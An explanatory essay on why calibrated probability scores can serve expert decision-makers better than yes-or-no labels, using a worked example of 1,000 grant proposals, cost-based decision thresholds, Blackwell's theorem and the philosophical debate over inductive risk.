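# Calibrated probability scores and yes-or-no labels as aids to expert decisions

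## What a label and a probability score each tell the person deciding

People often base decisions on advice about cases they have no time to examine closely. A surgeon gets a report on a tumour, a bank officer a credit check, and a fact-checker a warning that a post may be false. The adviser, whether a colleague or a computer program, can give a verdict ("malignant", "will default", "false") or a probability that the tumour is malignant, the borrower will default or the post is false. Which form helps people decide better depends partly on arithmetic and partly on how people respond to a number.

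Research funding illustrates the problem. UKRI, the public body that brings together the UK's research councils, says some of its funding calls have very high application volumes and low success rates. Expert review is slow, and the experts often disagree. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a correlation of only 0.2 between reviewers' judgements across 4,000 social science proposals. Some funders have therefore had software read proposals first. CRANE, a research network that UKRI supports, used AI to reject half of the proposals in a cybersecurity call before a human had looked at them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Ten days later the network promised to reassess all the applications, according to the magazine's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

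*AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 funding call by the "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, in which three language models screened 493 proposals and flagged 98 as unlikely to win funding. Two experienced evaluators checked each flagged proposal and returned it to the competition if either had a reasonable doubt. They returned 35. The evaluators could not have told from a bare flag which of the 98 were close calls.

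### A thousand proposals

Suppose a funder receives 1,000 research proposals, more than its experts can read. A model reads every proposal and gives each one a score, a number between 0 and 1 meant as the probability of a stated outcome. The outcome must be one that somebody could check. For now, the outcome is that a full panel of experts would judge the proposal worth funding, or "valuable" for short. A score of 0.60 then means a 60% chance that the panel would judge the proposal valuable.

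The model uses only four scores, and the proposals fall out like this:

| Score | Proposals | Valuable | Not valuable | Label with a cut at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 500 | 25 | 475 | "not valuable" |
| 0.20 | 300 | 60 | 240 | "not valuable" |
| 0.60 | 150 | 90 | 60 | "valuable" |
| 0.90 | 50 | 45 | 5 | "valuable" |
| All | 1,000 | 220 | 780 | |

Of the 1,000 proposals, 220 are valuable, so the base rate (the share of positives among all the items) is 22%. If the funder knows nothing else about a proposal, it should give that proposal a 22% chance of being valuable.

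A label is a yes-or-no verdict on an item, here "valuable" or "not valuable". In the last column of the table, a proposal is labeled "valuable" if its score is above 0.5. This gives 200 proposals labeled "valuable", of which 135 are valuable, and 800 labeled "not valuable", of which 85 are valuable. The 65 proposals wrongly labeled "valuable" are false positives, and the 85 wrongly labeled "not valuable" are false negatives. The labels are correct for 850 of the 1,000 proposals, though labeling every proposal "not valuable" would be correct for 780.

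The cut in the table doesn't have to be at 0.5. With a cut at 0.1, the "valuable" pile grows to 500 proposals, including 195 of the 220 good ones and 305 bad ones. The cut belongs at the funder's threshold, the probability above which acting on an item is better than not acting, given how bad each kind of error is. A funder that can read proposals easily and strongly wants to avoid missing a good one will want a low threshold.

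People who face the same decision can have quite different thresholds. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant so that the surgeon can choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Discussions with clinicians from different countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%, so a label cut at 50% would have suited none of them.

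### What drops out of the label

Of the 200 proposals labelled "valuable", 67.5% are valuable, and an expert who sees only the label has no reason to treat any of them differently. But one in ten of the 50 proposals scored 0.90 will not be valuable, compared with four in ten of the 150 scored 0.60. The "not valuable" label also combines proposals scored 0.20, which have a one in five chance of being valuable, with proposals scored 0.05, which have a one in twenty chance.

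This matters whenever the expert can choose where to spend time or money. If the funder can pay for only 50 projects, it can use the scores to pick the top 50 and get 45 valuable ones. With the labels, it can only draw 50 from the "valuable" pile, which gives it about 34 on average. If the experts have time to give 300 of the rejected proposals a second look, they can use the scores to pick the 300 at 0.20 and find 60 good proposals, while 300 picked at random from the "not valuable" pile would contain about 32. The biostatistician Frank Harrell's *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017) describes how marketing departments with a fixed advertising budget sort customers by the estimated probability of a purchase and go down the list until the money runs out, without needing to label anyone a "buyer" or a "non-buyer".

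A score also lets the funder pick out the unclear cases for expert review, which a single yes-or-no label cannot do. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) describes a scheme with two cut-offs. The system decides cases that score above the upper cut-off or below the lower one, and people review the rest. With cut-offs at 0.1 and 0.8, the funder would reject 500 proposals unread, including 25 good ones, and accept 50 unread, including 5 bad ones. These 30 errors compare with 150 if the funder acted on the labels alone. The experts would have to read the other 450 proposals, and the gain depends on how well they judge them.

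Harrell observes that a probability also gives the chance that a decision based on it is wrong. A doctor who decides against treating a patient with a 10% chance of disease has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a funder that turns down a proposal scored at 0.20 has a 20% chance of turning down a good one. A label gives no such figure, but an expert who has the model's track record can recover an average. Cases labelled "valuable" have been valuable 67.5% of the time, and cases labelled "not valuable" have been valuable about 11% of the time. With those averages, the label is in effect a score with two possible values.

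A label gives the reader a recommendation. Whoever set the cutoff has already weighed missing a good proposal against wasting time on a poor one, which may help a busy reader. But if the reader would have weighed the two differently, the label reflects someone else's priorities, and the reader cannot correct for that without the score.

### Two ways for a score to be good

This arithmetic assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that each score matches how often the items given that score turn out positive. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) uses the standard example of a forecaster whose "80% chance of rain" is followed by rain on about 80% of days. The invented model is calibrated by construction, since 90 of its 150 proposals scored 0.60 are valuable and the other rows match as well.

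Calibration is not enough to make a score useful. *Are Model Predictions Probabilities?*, an explainer from Google's PAIR research group, describes a place where it rains on half the days of the year and a forecaster gives a 0.5 chance of rain every morning. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Similarly, a model that gave all 1,000 proposals a score of 0.22 would be calibrated but wouldn't help anyone tell them apart.

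Such a model lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher scores to items that turn out positive than to those that do not. The usual measure is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. The invented model gets 0.84, so a randomly chosen valuable proposal scores higher than a randomly chosen one without value about 84% of the time. ADNEX gets 0.91 in the data that Van Calster and colleagues use.

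A model can discriminate well and still be very badly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues consider dividing every ADNEX probability by 100. The ranking of the patients and the discrimination score of 0.91 would not change, but even a woman at extremely high risk would fall below any sensible threshold and be advised against advanced surgery.

*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this in practice. The study tested Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities instead of text, as a detector of bad behaviour by AI systems, such as flattering a user or leaking private data. Jev ranked items well, with a median of 0.886 on the measure just described. But its average probability often did not match the benchmark's base rate, so a cut-off that worked on one set of cases did not carry over to another. The paper's remedy is to reset the cut-off each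 time, using ten items for which the answer is known. Jev's probabilities could have been used unchanged to rank items by suspicion, but someone who read 0.3 as "three chances in ten" would often have been misled.

### Where labels come from

In software, labels and scores usually come from the same program. A typical classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, first computes a score and then compares it with a cut-off to produce the label. *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, part of Google's machine-learning course, gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email 0.99 and another 0.51. With a cut-off of 0.5, both go into the spam folder; with a cut-off of 0.95, only the first does. Google PAIR adds that most applications ignore the exact score once they have the yes or no.

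Often nobody has chosen the cutoff. In scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, the command that returns labels has a hard-coded rule that marks an item positive if its probability is greater than 0.5. scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* warns that this default is "most certainly not ideal for most use cases". It separates the statistical problem ("what is the chance that it will rain tomorrow?") from the decision ("should I take an umbrella tomorrow?"). In one of its examples, tuning the cutoff to an insurance company's own measure of gain and loss sets it at around 0.02, which changes the labels but leaves the probabilities the same.

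The label in the "la Caixa" system depends on several choices. Its designers first divided past proposals into three classes by their peer-review scores, on a scale from 1 to 8. For the 2023 call, anything below 5.54 belonged to the bottom class. They then trained three models to predict the class and needed a rule for combining them. In a trial run on 546 proposals the year before, all three models flagged 116, at least two flagged 160, and at least one flagged 216. A proposal's label could therefore depend on whether the funder required unanimity, which is a choice about how cautious to be and has nothing to do with the proposal. The label is based on a probability that the proposal belongs in the bottom class. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues subtract this probability from 1, call the result a "quality score", and plot it section by section on charts meant to explain the flag to evaluators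 and, eventually, applicants.

A large language model used as a judge usually gives its verdict in words, and Guo and colleagues note that software must parse the text before anyone can rank the items or apply a cut-off. But the model chooses its words by assigning probabilities to the possible next ones, so a developer who can see these probabilities can use the probability of "unsafe" as a score. Some interfaces do not show them. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) shows that a user can still measure and correct the model's calibration by asking enough yes-or-no questions about whether the hidden probability is above or below a chosen value. The correction needs more data than it would if the probabilities were visible.

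Most software has already computed a probability score by the time it gives a label, so the practical choice is whether to check the score's calibration and pass it on, or discard it. A human reviewer who writes "valuable" may never have estimated a probability and would have to come up with one.

Whether to give experts the score depends on whether it is more useful than the label when used correctly, and whether experts do use it correctly. The arithmetic for the 1,000 proposals suggests that the score is more useful, at least for a funder with a fixed budget and a calibrated model. It can't show whether experts use the score correctly, because it assumes an expert who treats 0.60 as six chances in ten. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* points out that people must use a confidence score in a way consistent with what the model's designer intended. An expert who reads 0.60 as "more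 likely than not" and files the proposal with those at 0.90 is using the score as a label.

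## How the costs of error decide where to draw the line

An expert who correctly takes a score of 0.60 to mean six chances in ten still has to decide whether that is enough to act on. The answer depends on how bad it would be to act wrongly or to hold back wrongly.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a proposal has probability p of being valuable. The funder can have an expert read it in full or leave it unread. Reading a poor proposal (a false positive) costs C_FP, and leaving a valuable one unread (a false negative) costs C_FN. A correct choice costs nothing.

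Acting goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so over many proposals with the same score it costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average. Holding back goes wrong with probability p and costs p × C_FN on average. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), and dividing by the bracket gives the threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

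The threshold is 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad and 0.1 if missing a valuable proposal is nine times as bad as wasting a reading. It depends only on how bad the errors are relative to each other, so the funder doesn't need to put a monetary value on either.

Criminal trials show how far the ratio can move the line. The jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. At ten to one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) compares this with Benjamin Franklin's ratio of a hundred to one, which puts the threshold at 99%, and with the median ratio of five to one from a survey of US law students about burglary cases, which puts it at 83%. The paper also proves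 that accuracy, the share of labels that are correct, measures the harm from errors only if both kinds are equally bad. Accuracy was still the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of the three 2024 research conferences the paper surveyed.

The same formula appears in other fields in different notation. In medicine, *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold for treatment as a disease probability of 1 / (1 + benefit/harm), where benefit is what treatment does for a sick patient and harm is what it does to a healthy one. For weather forecasts, Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* considers a user who can pay C for protection or risk a loss L. Protecting needlessly wastes C, and failing to protect in bad weather costs L − C more than protection would have, so the threshold is C/L. Published estimates of that ratio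 include 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. Users who want to avoid a big loss more than its average cost would justify should act at an even lower probability.

People often confuse odds with probabilities when they calculate a threshold from the costs of errors. A scikit-learn code example sets the cost of a false positive at 1 and that of a false negative at 5, and gives the threshold as 1/5. That figure is the odds, and the corresponding probability is 1/6. *A Comparison of Decision Curve Analysis with Traditional Decision Analysis* (2021), a post by a biostatistician at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, works through the decision to biopsy a man for prostate cancer. On a scale where 1 is the best outcome, leaving a healthy man alone scores 1 and a needless biopsy scores 0.95, while finding a cancer scores 0.80 and missing one scores 0.35. The errors therefore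 cost 0.05 and 0.45, and the threshold is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.45), or 10%. This answer is right, but a reader pointed out in the comments that the post's formula for the odds is upside down.

One person can also need a different threshold for each case. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank deciding whether to refuse a credit card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing an honest one costs it $20 in annoyance. Approving an honest payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. Under the formula, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is above 40%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%, so no single cut-off on the fraud score suits both.

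### Three readers

For the 1,000 proposals, suppose one reading costs 1 unit and a valuable proposal is worth B units once read. Reading a poor proposal then costs 1, and missing a valuable one costs B − 1, its value minus the cost of reading it. The two costs add up to B, so the threshold is 1/B. B is also the largest number of proposals the reader would be willing to read to find one valuable one.

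Suppose three readers receive the same advice but value a good proposal differently. When the advice is a label, they know from the model's track record that 67.5% of the proposals labeled "valuable" and about 10.6% of those labeled "not valuable" are valuable. Each reader chooses whatever gives them the highest expected gain.

| Worth of a valuable proposal (B) | Threshold (1/B) | What the reader reads with scores | Net gain with scores | Net gain with labels |
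|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 200 proposals, at 0.60 and 0.90 | 70 | 70 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 500 proposals, at 0.20 and above | 1,060 | 880 |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 50 proposals, at 0.90 | 6.25 | 0 |

The reader with B = 2 reads the same 200 proposals with the scores or the labels, because the label's cutoff of 0.5 is also this reader's threshold. Of those proposals, 135 are valuable, so the gain is 2 × 135 − 200 = 70.

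With B = 8, a proposal is worth reading if its chance of being valuable is above 12.5%. A reader with scores can pick out the proposals at 0.20 and read those too. That reader goes through 500 proposals, finds 195 valuable ones and gains 8 × 195 − 500 = 1,060. A reader with labels can't pick them out, and the "not valuable" pile as a whole is below 12.5%, so that reader reads only the 200 proposals in the "valuable" pile, finds 135 valuable ones and gains 8 × 135 − 200 = 880.

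With B = 1.25, a proposal is worth reading only if its chance of being valuable is above 80%. The 50 proposals scored 0.90 are the only ones above that threshold, and reading them gives a gain of 1.25 × 45 − 50 = 6.25. Only 67.5% of the proposals labeled "valuable" are valuable, so reading them all would lose 31.25, and a reader who has only the labels does best to read nothing.

The label hurts readers with B between 1.11 and 1.67 or between 5 and 20. Readers with B between 1.67 and 5 lose nothing, because they want exactly the "valuable" pile. The label also doesn't hurt readers with B above 20, who should read everything, or below 1.11, who should read nothing. The reader with B = 8 doesn't need to know that figure exactly, since any value between 5 and 20 leads to the same 500 proposals.

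These totals measure gains from a single baseline, the situation before anyone reads anything. Elkan recommends this because totals of "costs" easily go wrong. In a table of costs published with a well-known set of German credit data, lending to someone who defaults costs a bank 5, turning away someone who would have repaid costs 1, and the two right decisions cost nothing. Suppose each of these four outcomes happens once. The bank loses 5 on the defaulter it lends to and earns 1 on the good borrower, for a net loss of 4. Lending to four good borrowers would have earned it 4, which is 8 more, but the published table gives a difference of 6. The mistake doesn't change the threshold, which is 1/6, because the threshold depends only on how much worse the wrong action is than the right one for each kind of customer. But a wrong baseline can distort a comparison of two advisers by their totals.

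### When there is room for only fifty

A reader with time for only 50 proposals should read the 50 most likely to be valuable, whatever the value of B. As calculated earlier, choosing by score gives this reader 45 valuable proposals, while choosing at random from the "valuable" pile gives about 34. With B = 2, the reader nets 2 × 45 − 50 = 40 with scores and 17.5 with labels, whereas without the time limit scores gave this reader no advantage.

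Flores and colleagues note that when somebody must pick a fixed number of items, only the order of the scores matters. The scores don't need to be calibrated for this purpose.

An adviser who knew about the 50 places could move the label's threshold to 0.8 and mark the right 50. But if the reader then found time for 100 proposals, the label would not help choose the second 50. Picking them at random from the remaining 950 would bring the total to about 54 valuable proposals, while picking those with the next-highest scores would bring it to 75.

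### When the reader can check first

Often there is a third choice between acting and holding back. Suppose that for 0.15 units the reader with B = 2 can get a check, such as a call to a specialist, that settles whether a proposal is valuable. The reader then reads the proposal only if it is valuable, for a gain of 2 − 1 = 1. The average gain per proposal is p − 0.15 for checking, 2p − 1 for reading straight away and 0 for skipping. Checking therefore beats skipping when p is above 0.15, and it beats reading straight away when p is below 0.85.

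| Score | Proposals | Gain from checking, each | Gain from reading, each | Best choice | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 500 | −0.10 | −0.90 | Skip | 0 |
| 0.20 | 300 | 0.05 | −0.60 | Check | 15 |
| 0.60 | 150 | 0.45 | 0.20 | Check | 67.5 |
| 0.90 | 50 | 0.75 | 0.80 | Read | 40 |

The total gain is 122.5 with scores and 105 with labels. With labels, the reader checks all 200 proposals in the "valuable" pile, since 0.675 lies between the two thresholds, and gains 0.525 on each. The "not valuable" pile isn't worth checking at 10.6%. So the reader with labels checks the 50 best proposals unnecessarily and misses the small gain from checking those at 0.20.

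Medicine has used this scheme since Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derived two thresholds for the probability of disease when a doctor can order a test. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests and acts on the result in between. The thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's benefits and harms.

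Reducing the check's result to yes or no can lose information, as it can with the first piece of advice. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that treating a graded test as simply positive or negative makes the range where testing is worthwhile look too narrow. Suppose a cheaper, less reliable check grades each of the proposals at 0.20 "strong", "mixed" or "weak". Of the 60 valuable proposals, 30 come back strong, 24 mixed and 6 weak. Of the 240 others, 12 come back strong, 108 mixed and 120 weak. A reader with B = 2 who sees the grades reads the 42 strong proposals, finds 30 valuable and gains 18, so the check is worth up to 0.06 per proposal. If the check reports both strong and mixed as "pass", 174 proposals pass and 54 of them are valuable. That is too few to justify reading them, so this reader would conclude that the check is useless.

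### Why the score can't do worse for an ideal user

In all these cases the score did at least as well as the label, and the same would be true with any other numbers. A proposal is labelled "valuable" if its score is above 0.5, so a reader with the scores can work out every label. That reader can then follow any plan that a reader with only the labels could follow, such as reading everything marked "valuable" and nothing else. Both would do the same thing with every proposal and get the same result, whichever proposals turn out to be valuable. The best use of the scores therefore can't be worse than the best use of the labels.

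The proof doesn't depend on the costs or on how many actions there are. It also holds if the reader has private information, such as impressions from meeting the applicants, because the reader has that information in either case.

Scores help because they let the reader split a pile that shares one label. For the reader with B = 8, reading the whole "not valuable" pile would lose 120, because the 300 proposals at 0.20 would gain 180 and the 500 at 0.05 would lose 300. With only labels, the reader can't separate the two groups and reads neither. Scores let the reader choose just the 300 and gain 180, which is the whole difference between 880 with labels and 1,060 with scores.

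The statistician David Blackwell proved a much more general result comparing any two sources of information about an unknown fact. The first source is at least as good as the second for every user and every decision if and only if someone who has only the first could imitate the second without learning anything more about the fact, using a random device such as a coin if necessary. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) calls the imitation a "garbling" of the original. A yes-or-no label is a garbling of the score it is made from, and making it requires no randomness.

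The proof that a source is better for everyone if it can imitate the other is much like the simple proof above. The converse, that a source which is better for everyone must be able to imitate the other, is harder to prove. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) proved it for facts with two possible states, such as "valuable" and "not valuable", and left the general case open. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) credited Sherman and Stein with proving it for sources that have finitely many possible messages, and removed that restriction.

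Blackwell notes that with two states, the comparison comes down to the two kinds of error. The label in the example lets through 8% of the poor proposals and loses 39% of the valuable ones, and its user cannot change those rates. A reader with scores can choose the same rates, or let through 39% of the poor proposals and lose only 11% of the valuable ones, or let through fewer than 1% and lose 80% of the valuable ones.

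The theorem does not rank every pair of sources. A label with its cut at 0.1 is better than one with its cut at 0.5 for the reader with B = 8, who gains 1,060 from it. It is worse for the reader with B = 2, who would read nothing because only 39% of the larger "valuable" pile would be worth having. The theorem also does not favour a model's score over a label from someone with different information. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, applies Blackwell's theory to calibrated experts and gives an example of two who only ever answer 1/4 or 3/4. Neither is much use alone, but the event happens exactly when they agree, so anyone who hears both knows for certain whether it will happen.

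Blackwell's order also doesn't show how much better one forecaster is than another. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) measures the gap between two forecasters as the largest advantage one has over the other in any decision, with the stakes put on a common scale. When both are calibrated, finding the gap only requires searching the possible thresholds. In the invented model, the label does the most harm at a threshold of about 0.106, which corresponds to a reader with B of about 9.4. This reader would exactly break even by reading the whole "not valuable" pile. With scores, the reader would gain about 265 from the same pile, as much as 28 valuable proposals are worth.

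### What the argument assumes

The proof shows that there is a good way to use the scores. Whether a reader finds it depends on conditions that real readers and models may not meet.

The reader needs to know what the scores mean, and calibrating them is the simplest way to ensure this. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) explains that a user can act on calibrated predictions as though they were the best possible ones, but calls perfect calibration an idealisation. Suppose the model reports 0.15 for the 500 proposals that really have a 5% chance. The reader with B = 8 takes this score at face value and reads all 1,000 proposals, because 0.15 is above 0.125. The gain is 760, which is less than the 880 from the labels, which haven't changed because 0.15 is still below 0.5. A reader who knew from past records that a score of 0.15 means a 5% chance would still gain 1,060.

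Small calibration errors may do little harm if the forecasts are otherwise informative. Feng and colleagues describe a forecaster who correctly says 0% or 100% on nearly every day, and on the few remaining days says 49% when the true rate is 51%, or the reverse. This forecaster is a better guide for every decision than a perfectly calibrated one who always says 50%. Still, a probability estimated from limited data is a guess. In *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, Manski (2021) studies doctors who treat such estimates as true when choosing between surveillance and aggressive treatment. He judges this habit by its maximum regret, the furthest it could fall short of the best choice.

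The reader also has to choose the right action for each score. If the reader with B = 8 treats 0.20 as "probably not" and skips those proposals, the gain is 880, the same as with labels. If that reader acts only on the proposals at 0.90, the gain falls to 310. In some experiments, people have decided at least as well with labels as with scores.

Finally, the argument ignores the attention that the scores require. For the reader with B = 8, the scores are worth 180 readings more than the labels, so they are the better choice as long as dealing with each of the 1,000 scores takes less than 0.18 of a reading. For the reader with B = 1.25, the limit is about 0.006 of a reading. The reader with B = 2 gains nothing from the scores in the basic problem, so any extra effort would make the labels the better choice.

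### When the label loses nothing

A label does as well as a score if its cut matches the threshold of everyone who uses it. With a cut at 0.125, the reader with B = 8 would get the full 1,060 from a yes or no, without doing any arithmetic. But whoever makes the labels has to know that threshold, and whether an adviser should set it is a separate question. No single cut would suit all three readers, because the reader with B = 8 needs it between 0.05 and 0.20, the reader with B = 2 between 0.20 and 0.60, and the reader with B = 1.25 between 0.60 and 0.90.

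The threshold also has to stay fixed. If readers can check proposals, even a single reader with known costs needs three labels instead of two. Marking proposals "skip", "check" or "read", with cuts at 0.15 and 0.85, would give the reader with B = 2 the full 122.5.

The other case is a model whose scores are almost always close to 0 or 1. If every score were below 0.02 or above 0.98, a label with its cut at 0.5 would lead any reader with B between about 1.02 and 50 to the same decisions as the scores. The more the scores spread toward the middle, the more readers will have thresholds that fall among them.

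## Whether the adviser should give a verdict or a probability

An adviser who chooses the cutoff for a label also decides how bad each kind of mistake is. Philosophers of science have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether scientists should make that judgment when they accept or reject hypotheses. The same question applies to advisers, because labeling a proposal valuable or not valuable means accepting or rejecting the hypothesis that it is valuable.

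### Why a verdict needs a value judgement

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot keep ethics out of their verdicts. Others had pointed out that scientists' values affect which problems they study and that scientists have biases. Rudner found these arguments weak, because choosing a problem comes before the scientific work, and a good scientist tries to remove bias.

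Rudner's own argument concerns scientific work itself, which includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses. Since no evidence ever fully verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, "in the typically ethical sense". We would want to be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but would accept less certainty that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether any of them had thought of the problem in that way.

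Conventions can hide the judgement. A researcher who tests a hypothesis statistically picks a significance level, the risk of rejecting the hypothesis when it is true. Rudner cites a textbook that lists 5%, 1% and 0.3% as the usual levels and adds that there is nothing sacred about them. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, a paper critical of Rudner's argument, gives an example of how much the choice matters. Researchers expose 100 rats to dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and find tumours in 25 of them, compared with 15 of 100 unexposed rats. If dioxin had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about 4% of the time. A researcher using the 5% level would therefore report that dioxin causes tumours, but one using the 1% level would not.

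Rudner is right that a verdict depends on a value judgement, and the threshold formula expresses that judgement as a number. He wants scientists to be precise about the value judgements they make. For the 1,000 proposals, that would mean printing the cut of 0.5 next to the label. Readers would then know that the label suits someone who finds the two errors equally bad, but those who disagreed still couldn't relabel the proposals using their own cut.

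### The physician and the veterinarian

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires weighing how serious a mistake would be. He concluded that scientists should report how probable hypotheses are rather than accept or reject them.

Jeffrey's main example is a batch of polio vaccine. A sample from the batch contains no live virus, which gives some probability that the whole batch is safe. He points out that we can't judge how bad a mistake would be from the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" alone, because it doesn't specify who will get the vaccine. We naturally think of children, but the vaccine might be for pet monkeys. A probability that is high enough for the monkeys could be too low for the children.

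Suppose a batch of vaccine is 99% likely to be safe. A veterinarian thinks that giving a monkey bad vaccine is 20 times as bad as leaving it without good vaccine, so the veterinarian should use the batch if it is at least 20/21, or about 95%, likely to be safe. A physician who thinks it is 1,000 times as bad for a child needs a probability of about 99.9%, and should wait for more tests. A scientist who reports 99% helps them both decide correctly, but calling the vaccine safe would mislead the physician, and calling it unsafe would mislead the veterinarian.

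Jeffrey allows one alternative, in which the scientist makes a separate decision for each use. For the funder's model, this would mean a separate list for each of the three readers in the previous section, redone whenever the consequences of a mistake changed for one of them. Jeffrey thinks this is hopeless for a scientific law, which people use in so many different decisions that there is no one answer to how bad it would be to accept it by mistake.

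### Why the strictest standard does not help

The scientist could instead adopt the strictest standard any user might need, so that "safe" always means safe enough for children. Jeffrey answers that this standard would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. In the example, the scientist would reject the batch, and the monkeys would go without a vaccine that the veterinarian rightly wanted to use.

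The same policy would work poorly for the funder. A label strict enough for the reader with B = 1.25 would mark only the 50 proposals scored 0.90. The reader with B = 2 would then gain 40 instead of 70, and the reader with B = 8 would do better to ignore the label and read all 1,000 proposals.

Jeffrey also doubts that anyone could work out what the strictest standard is. One difficulty is that guarding more strictly against one error makes the other more likely. A very high standard for calling a vaccine safe protects children from a bad batch, but during an epidemic it could leave more of them exposed to the disease.

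### Whether stating a probability is also a verdict

Jeffrey did not think his own view was fully satisfactory. It needs a good theory of how evidence determines the probability of a hypothesis, and he did not think there was one yet. Even if there were, he expected it to be very hard to use in practice. His view also doesn't look much like science as we know it, since textbooks on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations as laws, without probabilities.

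The practical difficulty is smaller for a computer program, which has usually computed a probability before it gives a label. The point about textbooks is less worrying than it looks, at least for advice, because when a law is almost certain, nearly every reader will make the same decisions whether or not the textbook gives its probability.

Rudner had already raised a serious objection to the idea of reporting only probabilities. He argued that a scientist who determines that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p. If accepting hypotheses requires value judgements, so does accepting this one. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses of any kind, including hypotheses about probabilities, but he considered the objection one of the greatest difficulties for his view.

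Another of his examples makes his reply easier to understand. A person will offer odds of up to four to one that the ice on a lake is thick enough to skate on. Those odds express a degree of belief of 80%, and the person doesn't first have to accept a theory that 80% is the right number.

The philosopher Heather Douglas thinks Jeffrey's answer leads to an endless regress, in which each probability needs another to support it. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* replies by following the chain for the rat experiment. The probability that dioxin is harmless depends on some statistical assumptions, on how likely this seemed beforehand, and on the probability that the pathologists read the tissue samples correctly and the two groups of rats were alike. Researchers can estimate that last probability informally and stop there. The chain is therefore short in practice, although a critic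 could still ask why it is reasonable to stop at that point.

For someone taking advice, it matters more how much harm a wrong probability does. Suppose the model gives a proposal 0.60 when the right probability is 0.55. The error misleads only readers whose thresholds are between those two numbers. A label cut at 0.5 misleads readers across much wider ranges of thresholds, even if all the probabilities behind it are right. The adviser can also choose between 0.55 and 0.60 without knowing what the reader stands to lose from a mistake.

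Recent philosophers disagree about how far Jeffrey's reply works. Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, defends it using theories of rational belief. Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, concludes that an idealised scientist who reasons entirely in probabilities does not have to make ethical judgements, but in some cases should. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that real advisers cannot avoid such judgements, partly because of how they have to report their results. For instance, an adviser who thinks an event is 50% likely but can report only "likely" or "unlikely" has to decide which way to err. Letting the adviser report the number would remove most of that problem.

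### Deciding what to believe and deciding what to do

The philosopher Isaac Levi disagreed with both Rudner and Jeffrey. In *On the Seriousness of Mistakes* (1962), he argued that accepting a hypothesis doesn't have to mean acting on it, since scientists can accept one because they want to find out what is true, without any practical aim. Audi (1982), in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, quotes Levi's description of Jeffrey's retreat to probabilities as "like crashing into Scylla to avoid Charybdis".

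Audi uses Rudner's drug example to illustrate Levi's distinction between whether a hypothesis is scientifically acceptable and whether it is reasonable to act on it. A scientist may accept that the drug is not toxic and still oppose its general use until there have been more tests. The same scientist might take the drug in a life-or-death emergency, since whether it is reasonable to act on the hypothesis depends on the action.

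Levi later worked out a rule for deciding what to believe. Seidenfeld explains in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi* that the rule balances getting an informative answer against avoiding a false one, and that Levi did not want people to confuse these aims with ethical or economic values. The investigator lists k possible answers to a question, chooses a level of boldness b between 0 and 1, and rejects every answer whose probability is below b/k. The investigator then believes that the truth is among the remaining answers.

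Each proposal has two possible answers, "valuable" and "not valuable". With b = 1, the rule rejects any answer with a probability below 0.5, which gives the original label. With b = 0.5, it rejects any answer with a probability below 0.25. The 50 proposals at 0.90 are then labelled "valuable", the 800 at 0.20 or below are labelled "not valuable", and the investigator suspends judgement on the 150 at 0.60.

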